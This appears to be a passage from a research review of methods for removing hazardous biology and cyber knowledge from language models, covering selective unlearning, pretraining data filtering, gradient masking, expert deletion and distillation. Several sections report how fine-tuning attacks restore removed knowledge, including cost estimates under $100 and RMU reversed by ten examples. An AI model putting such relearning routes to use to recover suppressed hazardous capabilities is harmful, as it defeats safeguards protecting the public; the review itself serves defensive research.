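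With the squared damping, switching from the forget gradient to the retain gradient lowered the answer probability after the attack from 37.5 to 23.8 per cent for facts about famous people in Qwen3.5 9B. The switch also helped on animal abuse and sycophancy in all three models, but made almost no difference on WMDP. With the original damping, the forget gradient usually worked better. The 4-to-40-fold results all come from the original version, and the ablations that favour the new version left out the adapter.

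The recommended method, RepSelect, uses SVD for the same purpose as NSRU's null-space projection, which is to find the directions to protect. But RepSelect damps each protected direction by an amount that depends on how much harmless text relies on it.

### Scale, attacks and replication

The largest model in these experiments has about 16 billion parameters, and the largest forget set has 894 short texts. A real body of hazardous knowledge would contain far more facts, and removing each one could add a little damage until the total reaches the limit and no more can be removed. RepSelect achieved more than half of its effect on animal abuse with ten examples, but nobody has shown anything similar for removing knowledge.

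The attacks were small too, and the one on biology used 282 short texts. Sondej and colleagues trained until recovery levelled off, but that doesn't show where recovery would level off for an attacker with a library of virology papers.

A failed attack is only informative if the same attack succeeds on other models. Chen and colleagues found fine-tuning settings on TOFU, including plain gradient descent with one pass through the data, that recovered nothing from any unlearned model, and they argue that such settings do not test robustness. The biology results for RepSelect come close to this problem, because NPO and the other older methods had removed so little under the strict damage limit that the attack had almost nothing to restore. On animal abuse, the attack clearly works, since a single pass reversed the older methods' unlearning. Xiao and colleagues' experiments with CIR and MCU have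 a clearer control, because their attack restored most of the security knowledge that RMU had suppressed.

CIR has the best independent support. Xiao and colleagues found large benefits with MLP breaking on all three of their data sets. They took the WMDP questions and forget texts, but not the dates, from Sondej and Yang. Li, Li and colleagues also ran CIR in their study of suppressors, where it preserved refusals under fine-tuning slightly better than their own method. No other team appears to have published a replication of MCU or RepSelect.

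No one has published a direct comparison of RepSelect with CIR or MCU. The five older methods in the RepSelect study do not filter out the largest components, so the 4-to-40-fold claim doesn't show whether RepSelect improves on CIR, an earlier method developed by two of RepSelect's three authors.

Larger tests will be hard to arrange. Sondej and Yang consider the shortage of good forget sets a bigger obstacle than limited computing power. Biologists and security experts would have to write the sets, and publishing them would be dangerous. They therefore suggest that government AI safety institutes coordinate the work.

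## Data filtering, removable parts and distillation

Even the most durable edits have held only against small attacks so far, so a developer about to publish a model's weights may want more protection. The alternatives all require more training. The developer can leave hazardous text out of the training data, steer what the model learns from that text into parameters that are easy to delete, or train a new model to imitate an unlearned one.

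### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92 per cent of documents contain few enough of these terms to pass without further checks. A small classifier scores the rest, and the filter removes those rated hazardous. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

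The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to score each answer without seeing the other options. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. When the models could see all the options, Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy slightly more than filtering did.

Filtering had a much larger advantage under fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. They estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by Circuit Breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

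Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This reduced the unwanted capability just as much and did less harm to the model's other capabilities. The effect grew with model size, and in models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering made training 7,000 times less efficient at producing the unwanted capability. Token filtering also withstood ten times as much fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

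Filtering sometimes removes less. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. This reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by only a third.

### What it costs to undo a filter

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2 with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. ESM-2 models learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data.

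Filtering had a larger effect in larger models. In the largest, it reduced the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124, while performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to how well a filter covers the most worrying ones.

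The protection was also cheap to undo. Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored almost all of the lost performance within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. The cost rose with model size, reaching $47 to $79 in the most expensive case, which took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could also undo the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

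The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with other safeguards and finds it much more effective, while the protein study measures the effort an attacker needs to restore the filtered capability and finds that it is small. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so that effort goes into teaching a new subject to a model that already knows the surrounding field. An unlearning method that removed the knowledge completely would raise the effort an attacker needs to about the same level.

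An attacker's main obstacle may therefore be getting data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly hazardous texts would probably be harder to assemble. But viral protein sequences are mostly public. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some viral families, the model got worse mostly on those families, which suggests that an attacker needs data on the specific family of interest. Permitted data can still help. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its original gap in predicting viral mutations.

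### Kimi K3.1 Pro and general skill

Filtering works poorly for abilities that a model can build from harmless material. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model 81 per cent, and the previous model, K3, 33.3 per cent.

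The uncut version beat K3 by 57.2 points, and the released model kept 47.7 of them, or 83 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed. It probably came from general skill at programming and at long, multi-step tasks, as the dual-use objection predicts. A company could remove more of the hacking ability only by making the model a worse programmer.

The small drop may have other causes. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts may not have affected pretraining, when a model learns most of its facts. The scores are also close to the maximum, which makes the difference look small. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, so the cuts might matter more on harder tasks.

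Filtering does little against tendencies either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a model can learn toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost any text.

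### Steering knowledge into parts that can be deleted

A filter also depends on correct labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Loosening a filter saves more useful text but leaves more hazardous documents in the training data.

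Their alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains on everything but reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer. Training then treats text differently according to its label:

- On text labelled hazardous, the whole network makes the prediction, but training updates only the reserved parameters.
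- On text labelled harmless, training switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On text with no confident label, training proceeds as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The LACUNA experiments planted knowledge with similar masks.

SGTM tolerates mislabelled data because the reserved parameters specialise in the subject. When the model trains on a hazardous text that the classifier missed, those parameters respond strongly, so they also receive much of the update. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, equivalent to only 0.7 per cent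 of the unlabelled text leaking into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage also fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then removed biology from the 254-million-parameter model, which they had trained on Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it on biology articles mixed with other text. It needed 92 million biology tokens to return to the level of an ordinary model. A model trained on data that excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed the same amount. A model trained on data that excluded only biology needed 85 million, and one unlearned with RMU needed 13 million.

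SGTM slowed training on general knowledge by 5 to 6 per cent, and its slightly weaker general performance may explain part of its resistance to fine-tuning. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match SGTM's general performance, its advantage over the biology-only filter disappeared late in fine-tuning. The models were also too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, so the experiments show only that they predict biology text less well.

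### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM has to be in place from the start of pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished models of one type, the mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, works as follows:

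1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most, compared with general text. Add copies of them as new experts and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts and run RMU on the remaining model to suppress what is left.

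The researchers then put each model through the same further training, 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions without life-science material. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions:

| Model | Original | REX: before further training | REX: after | RMU alone: before further training | RMU alone: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
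| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

REX kept far more of its effect than RMU did after further training, but the comparison doesn't measure an attack on a published model. Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back into the REX model before that training and deleted them again afterwards. The router could therefore send related tokens to those experts, and whatever the experts learned was deleted with them. Someone who downloads the public version would not have the hazardous experts, so all the updates would go into the remaining weights.

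Deletion also accounts for only part of the drop. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6. RMU therefore caused about 70 per cent of the drop, and its effects are easy to reverse, which may be why this model recovered the most. The Qwen3.5 result is better evidence that knowledge had moved, because putting the experts back into the cleaned model raised accuracy from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent.

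REX also reduces general knowledge. In Qwen3.5, deleting the experts alone lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.9 points, and the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2 points, from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. If the teacher has undergone unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student can learn only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but never affects those outputs.

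A model can match the outputs of one that was never trained on certain data and still hold knowledge from that data in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training two students to match the same teacher, a 100-million-parameter model trained only on English. One student started from random weights, and the other started from a model trained on both English and Korean. After distillation, both matched the teacher's outputs almost exactly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student previously trained on Korean relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher did.

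The researchers then replaced this ideal teacher with models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, by ordinary methods. Distilling these models into a fresh student slowed relearning in every case, sometimes to nearly the pace of a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Results varied with the teacher, and the weakest results came from an RMU teacher that had kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems right.

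A teacher can also pass on knowledge that its written answers don't show, because the student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities, including how they rank right answers against wrong ones. A developer should therefore check these probabilities before distilling.

The main drawback is the cost of training a whole new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing, then repair it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

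θ = (1 − α)θᵤ + αβN

where θᵤ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. If α = 0.6, the student keeps 40 per cent of each weight. A larger α makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge every document.

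The results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO slowed relearning in Google's Gemma 2 2B language model, but it reduced MMLU accuracy by nearly 5 per cent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and loss of general ability. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training did. A company with the full data could do better, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading model.

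### Facts supplied in the prompt

Removing facts from a model's weights doesn't stop the model from using them when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, but models with Circuit Breakers mostly didn't, because that method disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, whatever its source. Combining the two defences therefore protects against more attacks, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

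A model with a search tool can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this gives an attacker limited extra help, because a person could run the same search. The argument is weaker for a model that can combine many papers into a plan, because the person may be unable to do that.

### Choosing a route

If a company only lets users prompt a closed model, suppression with monitoring is often reasonable. SGTM and REX would also let the company keep a full version for approved researchers. With a filtered model, the company could instead give those researchers a database of dual-use knowledge that the model can read as needed.

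A company that sells fine-tuning still holds the weights and can inspect the customer's data. REX suits this case well, because the company can fine-tune the full model and delete the hazardous experts before serving the customer's copy, much as Jin and colleagues did in their test. If the model has no removable parts, the company should screen the data and test each copy for hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning. Limiting the amount of data would not be enough, because as few as ten unrelated examples have reversed RMU.

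For open weights, filtering the data before pretraining is the best-supported choice. SGTM is worth considering if the labels are unreliable, although the evidence comes from very small models. If the model already exists, distillation is the most promising route, especially if the developer already planned to distil a smaller version. None of these methods will keep public knowledge from an attacker with $100 and some skill at training models. If access to that knowledge would make the model too dangerous, the developer should not publish the weights.

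Sometimes a developer discovers only after release that a model has hazardous knowledge. If the model is closed, the developer can block the relevant requests immediately, apply a selective edit such as RepSelect, and filter the hazardous material out of the next model's training data. With an open-weight model, the developer can use REX or distillation to publish a cleaned version, but anyone who wants the hazardous knowledge can keep using the old one.
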